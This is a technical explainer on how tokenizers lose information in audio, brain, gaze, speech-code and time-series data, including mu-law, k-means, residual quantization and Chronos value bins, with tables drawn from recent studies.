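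More bandwidth won't help if a model can't use the sound it already receives. *WoW-Bench* (2025) used recordings of whales, dolphins and other marine mammals to test models that answer questions about sound. Performance didn't jump or drop at any particular sampling rate. The paper suggests this is because many of the calls have their main components within the range the models receive, and because the models do not do much better on basic listening tasks within that range than outside it. Many of their mistakes therefore probably concern details they received.

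### Unequal steps of loudness

Mel bins divide frequencies according to human hearing, and a rule called mu-law does something similar for the size of each sample. It was originally a method for compressing audio, and *WaveNet*, an early neural network for generating sound, used it to turn samples into tokens. After scaling the signal to the range from −1 to 1, mu-law calculates

F(x) = sgn(x) ln(1 + μ|x|)/ln(1 + μ),

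where sgn(x) is the sign of x and μ sets the strength of the compression. The software then divides F into equal bins. With the common choice of μ = 255, a sample at 1% of full amplitude has an F of 0.23, and one at 50% has an F of 0.88. Samples below 1% thus get almost a quarter of the bins.

A bin's width in the original signal is proportional to 1 + μ|x|, so a bin at full amplitude is about 256 times as wide as one near silence. An ordinary 16-bit recording allows 65,536 values per sample, and mu-law usually reduces these to 256. Each bin merges five or six neighbouring values near silence and about 1,400 near full amplitude.

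Mu-law is a sensible way to divide sound into 256 tokens when people will listen to the result. Equal bins would each merge 256 values, so a faint sound could lose nearly all its detail. With mu-law, the rounding error is at most about 2% of the sample's size for all but the quietest samples. Loud sounds therefore have larger errors, but they also mask errors better. Mu-law works less well if a signal's large values matter as much as its small ones, or if small errors add up.

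### Brain recordings

There is no obvious reason to use bins designed for audio on brain signals, but Cho, Gohil and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Sample-Level Tokenization Strategies for MEG Foundation Models*, tested mu-law on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. They reduced each recording to 250 samples per second for each of 52 brain regions and turned each sample into one token.

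The study compared mu-law with two other tokenizers. One used quantile bins, with boundaries set so that each bin held about the same number of samples. The other was a small neural network that learned its own tokens. One version of the network used only past and present samples, and a second version also used later ones. These two versions ended up with 97 and 121 tokens, while the quantile tokenizer had 108 and mu-law had between 54 and 256.

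Cho and colleagues converted the tokens back into signals and measured how much of the original variation these reproduced. Every tokenizer reproduced more than 97%, even for recordings from a different scanner, and the fixed bins reproduced more than 99% in the main test. Mu-law probably does well because brain signals, like sound, are usually near the middle of their range, where its bins are narrowest. But the measure gives most weight to the strongest parts of a signal, so a tokenizer could lose a weak rhythm that accounts for 0.5% of the variation with almost no effect on its score.

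Cho and colleagues then trained the same type of model on each set of tokens and had it generate new brain signals. Signals generated with the fixed bins had ripples in their frequency spectrum above 10 hertz that real recordings don't have. The learned tokenizers also better preserved the similarities and differences between people's brain signals. The learned tokenizer without access to later samples did best when generated signals had to be matched to the person they imitated, followed by mu-law with only 54 tokens.

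The fixed bins kept slightly more of the original signal, so information lost in the tokenizer probably doesn't explain these differences. It seems more likely that some tokens were easier for the model to learn from. The good result for 54 tokens fits this explanation, since the larger mu-law vocabularies preserved more detail but led to worse matches. But Cho and colleagues trained the model only once for each tokenizer, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

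In a more practical test, the model had to tell from brain activity whether people were looking at a famous, unfamiliar or scrambled face, or pressing a button. The choice of tokenizer made no significant difference. The test had only 19 participants, and its hardest version tested the model on only one new person, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Cho and colleagues conclude that simple fixed bins are good enough for most purposes, and that learned tokens may be worth the effort when differences between individuals matter.

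### Eye movements

Small rounding errors did more damage in a study of eye movements. *Tokenization of Gaze Data* (Rolff, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared several tokenizers on recordings of where people looked, using both the position of the gaze and its velocity, meaning the change in position from one sample to the next. Mu-law bins, quantile bins and k-means, which groups similar values together, each had 2,048 tokens. So did a tokenizer that rounds to learned codes, as many speech models do.

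The table gives the average errors for velocities in Ego-Exo4D, a dataset of skilled human activities. The second column gives the errors when Rolff and colleagues added up the velocities to work out where the person was looking.

| Tokenizer | Error of a single velocity | Error of the resulting position |
|---|---|---|
| Mu-law | 0.043° | 7.760° |
| Quantile bins | 0.635° | 1.995° |
| K-means | 0.472° | 1.716° |
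| Learned codes | 0.074° | 0.310° |

Mu-law had the smallest error for single velocities and by far the largest for positions. Rolff and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the data and the mu-law curve. A likely reason is that the rounding errors are mostly in the same direction. If an error of 0.01° repeats 100 times in the same direction, the position is off by a full degree, whereas errors in random directions largely cancel out. Quantile bins instead produce large errors for some single velocities, because each bin holds the same number of samples and rare fast movements have to share a few very wide bins.

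Rolff and colleagues also trained the language model GPT-2 on the tokens to predict where a person would look 100 milliseconds later. For gaze positions from Ego-Exo4D, the average error was 3.1° with mu-law and 2.3° with quantile bins. On another dataset, the average error with mu-law was 1,325°, more than three full turns. An error that large suggests a problem with scaling or decoding, so it is weak evidence against the bins.

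The summed errors are a problem only if a system stores velocities and later needs positions. A tokenizer that rounds each position directly makes a new error every time, but the errors don't build up. On the positions in Ego-Exo4D, mu-law's average error was 0.133°, about three times its error for a single velocity but far below the 7.8° error from adding up velocities.

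## Speech turned into learned codes

A mu-law tokenizer rounds one number at a time, using bins set by a formula. Tokenizers for speech models usually round a whole vector, which a neural network computes from a short stretch of sound. They learn from data which vectors to round to. This produces a sequence of code numbers that a language model can read and write much like text. A recording with 16,000 samples per second and 16 bits per sample uses 256,000 bits per second, while 50 codes per second from a list of 500 use only about 450.

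### Two ways to learn the codes

A neural codec learns its codes by compressing sound and rebuilding it. Mousavi and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a decoder follows the encoder and quantizer and turns the rounded vectors back into sound. Training penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt recordings, often using a second network that learns to tell the two apart. EnCodec, DAC and Mimi work this way. Their codes have to cover the voice and the background noise as well as the words, because the decoder needs all of these to rebuild the recording.

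Clustered speech units are made from the internal vectors of a speech model such as HuBERT or WavLM. These two widely used models learn, without transcripts, to predict hidden parts of a recording from the sound around them. As a result, their vectors, 50 for each second of speech, contain a lot of information about which speech sounds occur. K-means sorts a large sample of these vectors into groups, and the average of each group becomes one entry in the codebook. This procedure does not ensure that the original sound can be rebuilt from the units.

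Researchers often call the first kind acoustic tokens and the second kind semantic tokens, although Mousavi and colleagues point out that semantic tokens mostly capture speech sounds, not meaning. Some codecs, including Mimi, combine the two. Their first codebook is trained to match the vectors of a model like HuBERT, and later codebooks encode the remaining detail.

### Rounding to the nearest centre

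Vector quantization replaces a vector z with the closest entry in the codebook. If the entries are c₁ to c_K, the code is the number k that minimizes

‖z − c_k‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. A feature that varies ten times as much as another therefore counts 100 times as much. K-means places its centres so as to make the average squared distance small, which means that it mostly separates vectors along the directions in which they differ most.

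Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first is −6 for the vowel "a" and 6 for "i", plus or minus 2 depending on which of two speakers says it. The second is 1 for a high tone and −1 for a low tone. This gives eight equally common vectors, with −8, −4, 4 or 8 as the first number and 1 or −1 as the second. The table shows the error for different ways of placing the centres.

| Number of centres | What they separate | Average squared error |
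|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vowel | 5 |
| 2 | Tone | 40 |
| 4 | Vowel and speaker | 1 |
| 4 | Vowel and tone | 4 |
| 8 | Vowel, speaker and tone | 0 |

With two centres, separating the vowels gives the smallest error. Four centres could separate both vowel and tone, but separating the speakers instead of the tones gives a smaller error, so the tone is still lost. All eight vectors keep their tone only if there are eight centres.

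Residual quantization uses a series of codebooks, each of which rounds what the previous one left over. With three codebooks of two entries each, the vector (−4, 1) goes through these steps:

1. The first codebook contains (−6, 0) and (6, 0). The closer entry is (−6, 0), which leaves (2, 1).
2. The second contains (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The closer entry is (2, 0), which leaves (0, 1).
3. The third contains (0, −1) and (0, 1). The second of these matches exactly, so nothing is left.

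The three chosen entries add up to (−4, 1). Together, the six stored entries distinguish all eight vectors, whereas the best single codebook with six entries would preserve the tone of only four of them. But the model has to process three codes per step instead of one. With only two codebooks, the tone is lost again.

### Tone in Mandarin and Yorùbá

In many languages, the pitch of a syllable determines which word it is. The Mandarin syllable "ma" can mean mother, hemp, horse or scold, depending on its tone. Osakuade and King (2026) tested whether tone survives quantization in *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, using 170 hours of Mandarin from 400 speakers and 93 hours of Yorùbá from one speaker. They computed vectors with a HuBERT model suited to each language, then trained probes to identify each vowel and its tone from the vectors before and after quantization. They changed only the quantizer,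 and every quantizer had 500 codebook entries in total. The table gives F1 scores.

| Quantizer | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yorùbá vowel | Yorùbá tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| K-means | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Neural, one codebook | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Neural residual, four codebooks | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| K-means on the average of each vowel | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
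| Residual k-means | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

K-means left the Mandarin vowel score unchanged but lowered the tone score by 0.24. Osakuade and King give the same explanation as in the example above, that vectors differ much more between vowels than between tones, so the centres mostly separate vowels. They did not report the size of these differences, but the residual method supports their explanation. It first sorts the average vector of each vowel into 50 groups, which mainly capture the vowel's identity. It then subtracts the group's centre and sorts what remains into 450 groups, which capture tone much better. *ProsoCodec* (2026), a codec for changing one person's voice into another's, uses a similar idea. It receives the words and the speaker's identity separately, so that its limited codes can represent intonation and rhythm.

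Timing is probably a second cause. K-means rounds each vector separately, but most Mandarin tones are pitch movements that last the whole vowel. Averaging a vowel's vectors before clustering removes this movement, and it lowered the Mandarin tone score to 0.57. It hardly affected the Yorùbá score, since Yorùbá tones are mostly steady pitch levels.

Enlarging the codebook raises the Mandarin tone score slowly, from 0.80 with 1,000 entries to 0.87 with 5,000. Even with 10,000, the score remained below the 0.94 of the original vectors. Four residual codes from lists of 125 scored only 0.82, although they carry up to 27.9 bits, compared with at most 12.3 for one code from a list of 5,000. The advantage of residual codebooks here is their small vocabulary, which is easier for a language model to learn, rather than more efficient use of bits. Residual k-means also requires the start and end times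 of each vowel, and finding them usually requires a transcript.

The size of the loss depends on the test. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (2024), found that clustering Mandarin vectors into 200 groups lowered the tone score from 0.79 to 0.49 and the vowel score from 0.99 to 0.86. Both studies used the same collection of recordings, and each used a HuBERT model trained on Mandarin, yet the tone score before quantization was 0.15 lower in the earlier one. The exact scores are therefore less reliable than the pattern, which is the same in both studies.

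### From vowels to whole systems

A probe given only one vowel can't show how often a complete system will get a word wrong. If someone says they rode a "ma", the rest of the sentence shows that they mean a horse. A larger network may also extract more from the codes than a small probe can. Since a vowel typically has 5 to 10 codes, their order may reveal its tone even if no single code does. But a complete system may also fail to use tone that a probe detects easily.

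Some evidence from speech synthesis suggests that the loss matters in practice. In *ToneUnit*, Tao, Tan and colleagues (2024) turned Mandarin recordings into 1,000 clustered HuBERT units and trained a synthesizer to turn these back into speech. They found that synthesis from such units tends to produce the right syllables with the wrong tones. A speech recognizer got 18.2% of the characters wrong in the synthesized speech, compared with 6.5% in the original recordings.

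Tao and colleagues then trained a tokenizer on transcripts that mark the tones. It rounds four numbers to 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels, which also makes 1,000 codes. The error rate was 12.9%, compared with 25.8% when clustering the vectors of the same type of speech encoder. For the vowel "a", the most common codes now differed completely between tones: 806, 815 and 807 for the high tone, but 4, 3 and 9 for the rising one. In English, where the transcripts had no tone marks, the same method reduced word errors only from 4.9% to 4.3%. The much larger improvement in Mandarin suggests that missing tones caused many of the errors. However, Tao and colleagues did not test a synthesizer that receives continuous vectors, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors come from the synthesizer.

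### Do the speaker's voice and intonation survive?

Researchers disagree about whether information about the speaker survives, partly because they mean different things by "survive". Mousavi and colleagues write that clustered units tend to lose this information. In *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, Yeh and Tang (2024) conclude that it is "sufficiently present". They measured how well networks could recover three kinds of information from one layer of HuBERT. Speaker error is the error rate in deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, where guessing gives 50%.

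| Input | Errors in speech sounds | Pitch error | Speaker error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vectors | 7.3% | 41.0 Hz | 6.5% |
| K-means, 1,024 entries | 23.3% | 72.9 Hz | 21.5% |
| Eight residual codebooks of 1,024 | 14.8% | 64.7 Hz | 12.8% |

Clustering more than tripled the speaker error, but the codes still identify speakers much better than guessing would, so both descriptions are reasonable. Yeh and Tang add that such tests show only the minimum amount of information present.

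They also tested what k-means discards by subtracting the chosen centre from each vector. From this remainder, networks identified speech sounds with an error of 8.3% and speakers with an error of 7.3%, almost as well as from the full vectors. The remainder therefore contains information about both the words and the voice, so clustering does not neatly separate the two. Real features overlap more than the vowel and tone coordinates in the example above.

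The dispute extends to prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech. In *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025) think researchers reached different conclusions because they judged tokens by how well a system performed with them, which also depends on the system and its training data. Onda's team instead edited recordings and compared the tokens before and after. When they raised the pitch of a single word by 15%, only 5.9% of its tokens changed with 100 HuBERT clusters, and 9.4% changed with 2,000. In the last layer of emotion2vec, a model that also learns to represent the emotion of a whole recording, 32.4% of the tokens changed with 100 clusters.

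Onda and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't necessarily work out the pitch from a changed token. Making a tokenizer more sensitive to pitch can also make it more sensitive to who is speaking. When they trained the 2,000 HuBERT clusters on emotional speech instead of neutral reading, the share of tokens that changed with pitch rose from 9.4% to 11.0%, and the difference between the tokens of two people saying the same sentence rose from 56.3% to 61.6%. With 2,000 clusters, averaging 9 or 11 neighbouring vectors before clustering made tokens from HuBERT's last layer more sensitive to prosody and less sensitive to the speaker.

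Loudness can disappear before quantization. Making a whole recording louder changed almost none of the tokens from HuBERT or data2vec, another speech model. Data2vec subtracts the mean μ of the samples and divides by their standard deviation σ. If someone multiplies every sample x by a positive factor β, this gives

(βx − βμ)/(βσ) = (x − μ)/σ,

which is the same as for the original. The overall volume is therefore lost, whatever the size of the codebook. A real shout would still differ from quiet speech in other ways, such as pitch, and a single loud word would stand out from the words around it.

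### Emotion after compression

Neural codecs vary widely in how well they preserve emotion. In *AffectCodec*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2026) compressed recordings with different codecs, rebuilt them and tested how well emotion recognition still worked. The table gives the F1 scores for CREMA-D, a set of recordings by actors.

| Recording | Kilobits per second | Emotion score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.594 |
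| EnCodec | 1.5 | 0.411 |
| EnCodec | 3 | 0.457 |
| EnCodec | 6 | 0.499 |
| DAC | 6 | 0.591 |
| AffectCodec | 4 | 0.629 |

DAC kept nearly all of the recognizable emotion using the same number of bits as EnCodec, so the loss depends on the codec's design as well as the amount of compression. AffectCodec, which Shi and colleagues trained with guidance from an emotion model, scored higher than the original recordings. Since processing can't add information about the speaker's feelings, the codec must have made the existing information easier to recognize. For another dataset with the same result, Shi and colleagues suggest that the codec removes distracting differences between recordings. It may also exaggerate emotional cues.

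DAC does less well on a second measure. Shi and colleagues used emotion2vec vectors to compare the original and rebuilt recordings, and DAC's similarity score was only 0.79, compared with 0.73 for EnCodec and 0.94 for AffectCodec. Small changes in expression may affect this score even if the emotion is still recognizable.

The codes can be used to rebuild the sound, but a language model usually takes them directly as input. Mousavi and colleagues tested this second use by training small networks on the codes of seven tokenizers. The continuous vectors in the table come from WavLM. Intent means what the speaker wants a voice assistant to do.

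| Input | Codes per step | Emotion accuracy | Intent accuracy | Speaker error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous vectors | – | 63.1% | 86.1% | 2.1% |
| Clustered WavLM | 6 | 63.2% | 78.7% | 13.5% |
| EnCodec | 2 | 45.5% | 42.9% | 18.3% |
| EnCodec | 32 | 43.0% | 33.7% | 10.1% |
| SQ-Codec | 4 | 41.3% | 58.1% | 9.7% |

The clustered units did as well as the continuous vectors at recognizing emotion, but even the best tokenizer for recognizing speakers, SQ-Codec, had more than four times the error of the continuous vectors.

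The two EnCodec rows show that some of the failures are unread distinctions. Going from 2 codebooks to 32 only adds codes, so it can't remove information, but accuracy fell for both emotion and intent. Mousavi and colleagues attribute this to the larger and more complicated input. DAC's codes, too, probably keep much of the emotion in a form that a small network has trouble using. In Shi and colleagues' test on IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, recordings that DAC had rebuilt scored 0.315 for emotion, about the same as the originals at 0.313. But when Mousavi and colleagues' networks read the codes of a slightly different version of DAC, they recognized only about 45% of the emotions in the same dataset.

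### Discrete codes or continuous vectors

A speech model can also skip the rounding and pass the encoder's vectors straight to the language model, as image models do with patches. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?*, compared the two methods using the same speech encoders. These are the results for WavLM and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Task | Discrete codes | Continuous vectors |
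|---|---|---|
| Emotion, accuracy | 36.12% | 65.87% |
| Intent, accuracy | 66.96% | 85.57% |
| Transcribing clear speech, word errors | 2.96% | 1.65% |
| Identifying speech sounds, errors | 7.02% | 10.44% |

A larger language model given codes was no better at recognizing emotion than Qwen1.5-0.5B, which is about a sixteenth of its size and had reached 37.98%. With continuous vectors, the larger model raised accuracy from 59.45% to 65.87%. This suggests that the codes lacked much of the information about emotion, although Wang and colleagues also trained the two language models differently.

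The poor result for emotion in Wang and colleagues is evidence against their particular tokenizer, and much weaker evidence against discrete codes in general. Mousavi and colleagues found no loss of emotion in clustered WavLM units on the same dataset, but their tokenizer produced up to six codes per step, while Wang and colleagues used only one, taken from the last layer. Wang and colleagues also merged repeated codes and then applied byte-pair encoding. Merging turns both 17, 17, 17, 42 and 17, 42, 42 into 17, 42, so the length of each sound is lost.

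Another way to keep more detail is to split each vector into parts and give each part its own codebook. In *Bridging the Gap between Continuous and Informative Discrete Representations*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used this method to reduce word errors by 21.8% compared with ordinary k-means. They tested only speech recognition, so it is unclear how much tone or emotion the method preserves.

Codes worked better than continuous vectors for identifying speech sounds, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the clusters already resemble such sounds. *Are discrete units necessary for Spoken Language Modeling?* (2022) argues more generally that discarding irrelevant detail forces a model to focus on language, and that using too many clusters brings that detail back. This is a good reason to use few codes if only the words matter. Codes also take up less space and make training faster.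 In Wang and colleagues' setup, continuous vectors took up 819,200 bits per second and codes at most 650, and training with codes took about a quarter of the time.

### What current voice models receive

Several recent voice models use continuous vectors for listening and discrete codes for speaking. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, for example, a component called the Thinker receives continuous audio vectors and writes text, and another called the Talker produces speech as codes from several codebooks (*Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2026). The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the same division in the previous version, and *OmniACBench* (2026) lists other open models with a similar design. Continuous vectors preserve more detail for understanding, while codes let the model choose the next sound from a fixed list, as it does with text.

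Other models receive both continuous vectors and discrete tokens. Kimi-Audio adds the vectors to the embeddings of its discrete tokens (*Kimi-Audio Technical Report*, 2025). *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes a model that receives the two as separate streams, with 6,561 possible codes in the discrete stream. Older models such as SpeechGPT and AudioPaLM used only clustered units. All of these models have published designs, and the mix may be different among closed models.

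Continuous input avoids the loss from rounding but not earlier losses. Kimi-Audio and HyperCLOVA X both use encoders based on Whisper, which receives only mel bins. Qwen3.5-Omni's encoder produces 6.25 vectors per second, so each vector covers 160 milliseconds and a short syllable may get only one. When Wang and colleagues tested combining neighbouring vectors, word errors rose more sharply once three or more were merged into one.

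Models also do not use much of the information they receive. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) found that the audio encoders of all the models it tested strongly represented information beyond the words, such as emotion and speaking style, but that the models differed in how they used it later. *GlobeAudio* (2026) shows that at least one model uses some of this information. Qwen3-Omni-Flash's accuracy on questions about recordings was 8.69 percentage points lower when it received a transcript instead of the sound. The likely reason is that the transcript lacks prosody, but it also lacks background noise and the sound of the voice. A monitor that reads only transcripts would miss all of these.

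A clean test keeps the words the same and changes the voice. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) does this with 189 sentences, each spoken with two contrasting emotions. The model has to choose between two replies, and only the tone of voice determines which one fits. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) adds a comparison with text by giving the model a recording, a plain transcript, or a transcript with a note such as "(with sadness)". Models did better with the recording than with the plain transcript, and best with the note. Evidently, they could respond to the emotion when the prompt named it, but they picked up only part of it from the voice. Such a model may benefit more from a separate emotion recognizer that writes its result into the prompt than from a finer codebook.

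## Sensor readings sorted into value bins

Thermometers, electricity meters and stock exchanges all produce series of numbers over time. A transformer can forecast such a series much as it continues a text, if a tokenizer first sorts the numbers into bins. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) at Amazon presented a well-known forecaster of this kind in *Chronos*. Its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, no longer use bins, as Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Series as Language*, so the original is now mainly of historical interest. But its tokenizer is simple enough that we can work out on paper much of the information it loses.

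Chronos first calculates the scale s of a series, which is the average absolute value of the C readings it receives:

s = (|x₁| + … + |x_C|)/C.

The tokenizer divides each reading by a scale factor, s, and rounds the result to the nearest of 4,094 evenly spaced values from −15 to 15. Two extra tokens, one for missing values and one for the end of the series, bring the vocabulary to 4,096. In the original units, neighbouring values are 30s/4,093 apart, or about 0.0073s. The model receives bin numbers and predicts more of them, which the software converts back to values and multiplies by s.

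The division removes the scale of the readings. The series 1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30 get the same tokens, so the model can't tell a small pump from a large one. This does little harm to a forecast, because the software restores the scale afterwards, but it matters if a high level is the warning sign. Chronos also receives no dates or sampling intervals, so hourly and daily readings with the same values look identical.

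An untrained model has no information about the order of the bins. Bins 2,000 and 2,001 are just two entries in its vocabulary, and the training objective penalizes probability on a neighbouring bin as heavily as on a distant one. The model has to learn from the data which bins are close together. It evidently does, since Ansari and colleagues found that its forecasts spread over neighbouring bins.

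### Small changes around a large value

Suppose a sensor reads about 1,000 and varies by one unit either way. The scale is then 1,000, and each bin is 7.3 units wide. The bin around the average runs from 996.8 to 1,004.2, so every reading gets the same token and the model receives a constant series.

If all the readings are positive, dividing by s makes their average exactly 1, and the bin that contains 1 runs from 0.9968 to 1.0042. Any such series that stays within 0.3% of its average, whatever that average is, therefore becomes one repeated token. The choice of unit can also matter. If a room's temperature varies by half a degree around 20 degrees Celsius, the readings spread over several bins, but in kelvin the same temperatures lie around 293 and all fall into one bin.

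Ansari and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a sine wave that they shift upwards to averages of 1, 10 and 50. A wave that swings one unit either way around 50 passes through only seven bins. For such series, they suggest standardization, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation. They made division by s the default instead because it leaves zero at zero, and zero often means something, such as no sales or no solar power at night.

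### Spikes beyond the last bin

The opposite failure affects series that are mostly near zero. Ansari and colleagues constructed series of zeros with a spike of height 1 every n readings. The scale is then 1/n, so the highest value a token can represent is 15/n. With a spike every 10 readings, the limit is 1.5 and the spike fits. With a spike every 50 readings, the limit is 0.3, so the tokenizer clips the spike to less than a third of its height.

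The same limit applies to forecasts. Chronos can't predict a value above 15s, so it can't forecast some strong trends. It forecast a straight upward trend well but had trouble with exponential growth. Ansari and colleagues suspect that a lack of such examples in training also contributed.

A clipped spike may still affect the other tokens. Suppose a sensor normally reads 1, and one of 512 readings jumps to 20 or to 100. Either jump gets the highest token, but the larger one raises the scale more, so the ordinary readings become 0.84 instead of 0.96 and get different tokens. Since the scaled readings always have an average absolute value of 1, a program could estimate the spike's scaled height by subtracting the other readings from the total. A model would have to learn this calculation over the whole window, which seems unlikely unless training rewards it. If two readings are clipped, this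 method gives only their combined size.

### Where to put the bins

Readings usually cluster in a small part of the range, so evenly spaced bins leave many tokens almost unused. Normal spacing sets the bin edges so that each bin covers an equal share of a bell curve. Quantile spacing gives each bin an equal share of the actual training data.

Take eight bins for readings measured in standard deviations from the average. Even spacing might put the edges at every whole number from −3 to 3. Normal spacing puts them at 0, ±0.32, ±0.67 and ±1.15. The two choices merge different readings:

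| Two readings | Even spacing | Normal spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | Same token | Different tokens |
| 1.2 and 3.5 | Different tokens | Same token |

If the number of bins is fixed, making them narrower near typical values makes them wider in the tails, where rare events lie. A reading of 1.2 is routine, while one above 3.5 occurs about once in 4,300 readings if the data follow a bell curve, and may be a fault. Quantile spacing has the same problem, as with the rare fast eye movements. With 1,000 quantile bins, each bin holds 0.1% of the training data. If a machine overheats in the hottest 0.1% of its readings, slight and severe overheating get the same token. This would barely raise the average error, because so few readings are affected.

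Ansari and colleagues chose even spacing because new data may be distributed very differently from the training data. Götz, Kollovieh and colleagues (2026) made the same choice in *Byte Pair Encoding for Efficient Time Series Forecasting*. They compared 500 tokenizers that differed in preprocessing and in whether the bins were spaced evenly, by a normal distribution or by the data. But their tokenizer merges frequent runs of bins into longer tokens, much as byte-pair encoding merges letters. They were balancing small rounding errors against short sequences, so the result may not apply to a model with one token per reading.

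### A test of spacing and vocabulary size

In *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (November 2025), Roger, Legate and colleagues tested how spacing and scaling affect forecasts. They trained the 600-million-parameter version of Qwen3, a language model, on time series using vocabularies of 512, 1,024 or 4,096 tokens. The table gives the average forecast error relative to that of a forecast that repeats the previous value, so lower is better.

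| Scaling and spacing | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by s, even spacing (as in Chronos) | 4.868 | 3.147 | 2.473 |
| Divide by s, normal spacing | 2.813 | 2.519 | 2.554 |
| Standardize, even spacing | 2.342 | 2.389 | 2.594 |

With 4,096 tokens, the three tokenizers were within about 5% of one another, and the Chronos method was slightly ahead. With 512 tokens, the Chronos method's error was roughly twice that of standardization. The gap was just as large when the models started from random weights instead of Qwen's. Standardization worked well even with evenly spaced bins, so how a tokenizer scales a series can matter as much as where it puts the bin edges.

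Before training, Roger and colleagues also calculated the error of a perfect predictor, which always picks the right bin and so has only rounding error. With 1,024 tokens, the trained models in the second and third rows had lower error than a perfect predictor using the Chronos bins. With 512 tokens, the model that used the Chronos bins had about the same error as a perfect predictor, so a better model with those bins would have helped little.

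These averages don't show how well the models forecast rare extremes, where normal spacing should do worst. Roger and colleagues also report perfect correlations between forecast error and a measure of how evenly the data use the tokens, but each correlation is based on only three tokenizers, and three items fall in a given order by chance one time in six.

Ansari and colleagues also varied the vocabulary size. With more tokens, single-value forecasts scored slightly better, while probability forecasts scored better at first and then worse. They expect a trade-off because too few bins cause large rounding errors, while too many leave each bin with too few training examples. Text vocabularies have a similar problem with rarely trained entries.

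### What the edges reveal before training

For Chronos, the bin edges and the scaling rule are enough to predict both the flat line at 1,000 and the clipped spikes. They also show that two readings within the range always get different tokens if they are more than 0.0073s apart, and that rounding changes a reading by at most half that amount. Götz and colleagues give the general formula for M evenly spaced bins between a lower limit a and an upper limit b:

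largest error = (b − a)/(2M).

Each series is standardized, and the bins cover values from −5 to 5. The largest error within that range is therefore 0.040 standard deviations with 126 bins, 0.135 with 37 and 0.227 with 22. For values outside the range, the error can be arbitrarily large.

The bin edges don't predict which tokenizer will produce the best forecasts. In 25 of 35 combinations of dataset and model size, Götz and colleagues got the lowest error from the tokenizer with only 22 bins. Coarse bins make more stretches of a series look alike, so the tokenizer can merge them into longer patterns that are easier to learn. Coarse bins also hide some noise. In a separate test, models with 37 bins did worse on four of five datasets when they received one token per reading instead of merged tokens, which suggests that the longer patterns account for part of the gain.

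Context can also make up for some of the rounding. Software normally converts a predicted bin back to the value at its centre. Götz and colleagues instead use the average of all training readings that fell into the same bin after the same previous bin. For example, if a temperature has just risen from the 19-to-20-degree bin into the next one, it's probably closer to 20 than to 21. Across five datasets, this removed between 0% and 96.9% of the rounding error. It helped most with readings taken every 15 minutes from electric transformers and hardly at all with road traffic. However, the average reflects typical readings, so it may be wrong about the unusual reading that signals a fault.

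### Extreme values in practice

An extreme value can damage a forecast even if the tokenizer preserves it. Götz and colleagues added random spikes of three standard deviations to about 1% of the readings in a dataset of electricity use. This raised the squared error of a small Chronos model by 52.5%, compared with 19.4% for a model of the same size that used their own tokenizer. Spikes of this size would normally lie well inside the range Chronos's tokenizer covers, so clipping probably doesn't explain the damage.

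Stock returns are a good test of how binning handles extremes, because very large moves are more common than a bell curve predicts. If a stock moves by 1% on an average day, the Chronos bins cover moves of up to 15% in either direction, and each bin is about 0.007 percentage points wide. A 10% fall still gets its own narrow bin, but falls of 20% and 30% both go in the lowest bin.

Noguer i Alonso and Franklin (2026) tested Chronos and other forecasters on stock returns in *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting*, but their results can't show how much clipping matters. They compared the models by average error on 20-day forecasts for five large US companies, which reveals little about how the models handled a few extreme days. Models beat a constant forecast of zero return by a statistically significant margin in only two cases, and the gains were tiny. One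 of the two was Chronos on Amazon shares, so the bins evidently didn't prevent it from beating that forecast.

*Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025), a larger study, reports much worse results. For US stocks, the public version of Chronos had an out-of-sample R² of −46.9% with five days of history and −1.4% with 512 days. A negative value means that the model's squared errors were larger than those of a simple benchmark forecast. Clipping is an unlikely cause, because it limits how extreme a forecast can be. A smaller Chronos model trained only on financial data avoided the severe errors with short histories, which suggests that they came mainly from what the public model had learned from other kinds of data.

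### From bins to patches

Many newer forecasting models, including Chronos-2, use patches instead of bins. Each patch is a stretch of consecutive readings, which a learned network turns into one vector, as with image patches. Noguer i Alonso and Franklin say Chronos-2 uses bins, but this conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' account.

With patches of 16 readings, a series of 512 readings takes up 32 positions. The forecaster PatchTST by default turns each patch into a vector of 128 numbers, which has ample room for all 16 readings, so a change from 999 to 1,001 can survive. But some detail may be lost if a patch is very long and its vector is short. Patch models also usually normalize each series first, so they may lose its absolute level, as Chronos does.

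Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* that patches distort the cycles in a series. A patch of L readings can separate two cycles only if their frequencies differ by at least 1/L cycles per reading. Suppose a machine has two vibrations, one repeating every four seconds and the other every five, and a sensor takes one reading per second. Their frequencies, 0.25 and 0.20, differ by 0.05. A patch of 16 readings cannot separate them because it needs a difference of at least 0.0625, while a patch of 20 readings just can.

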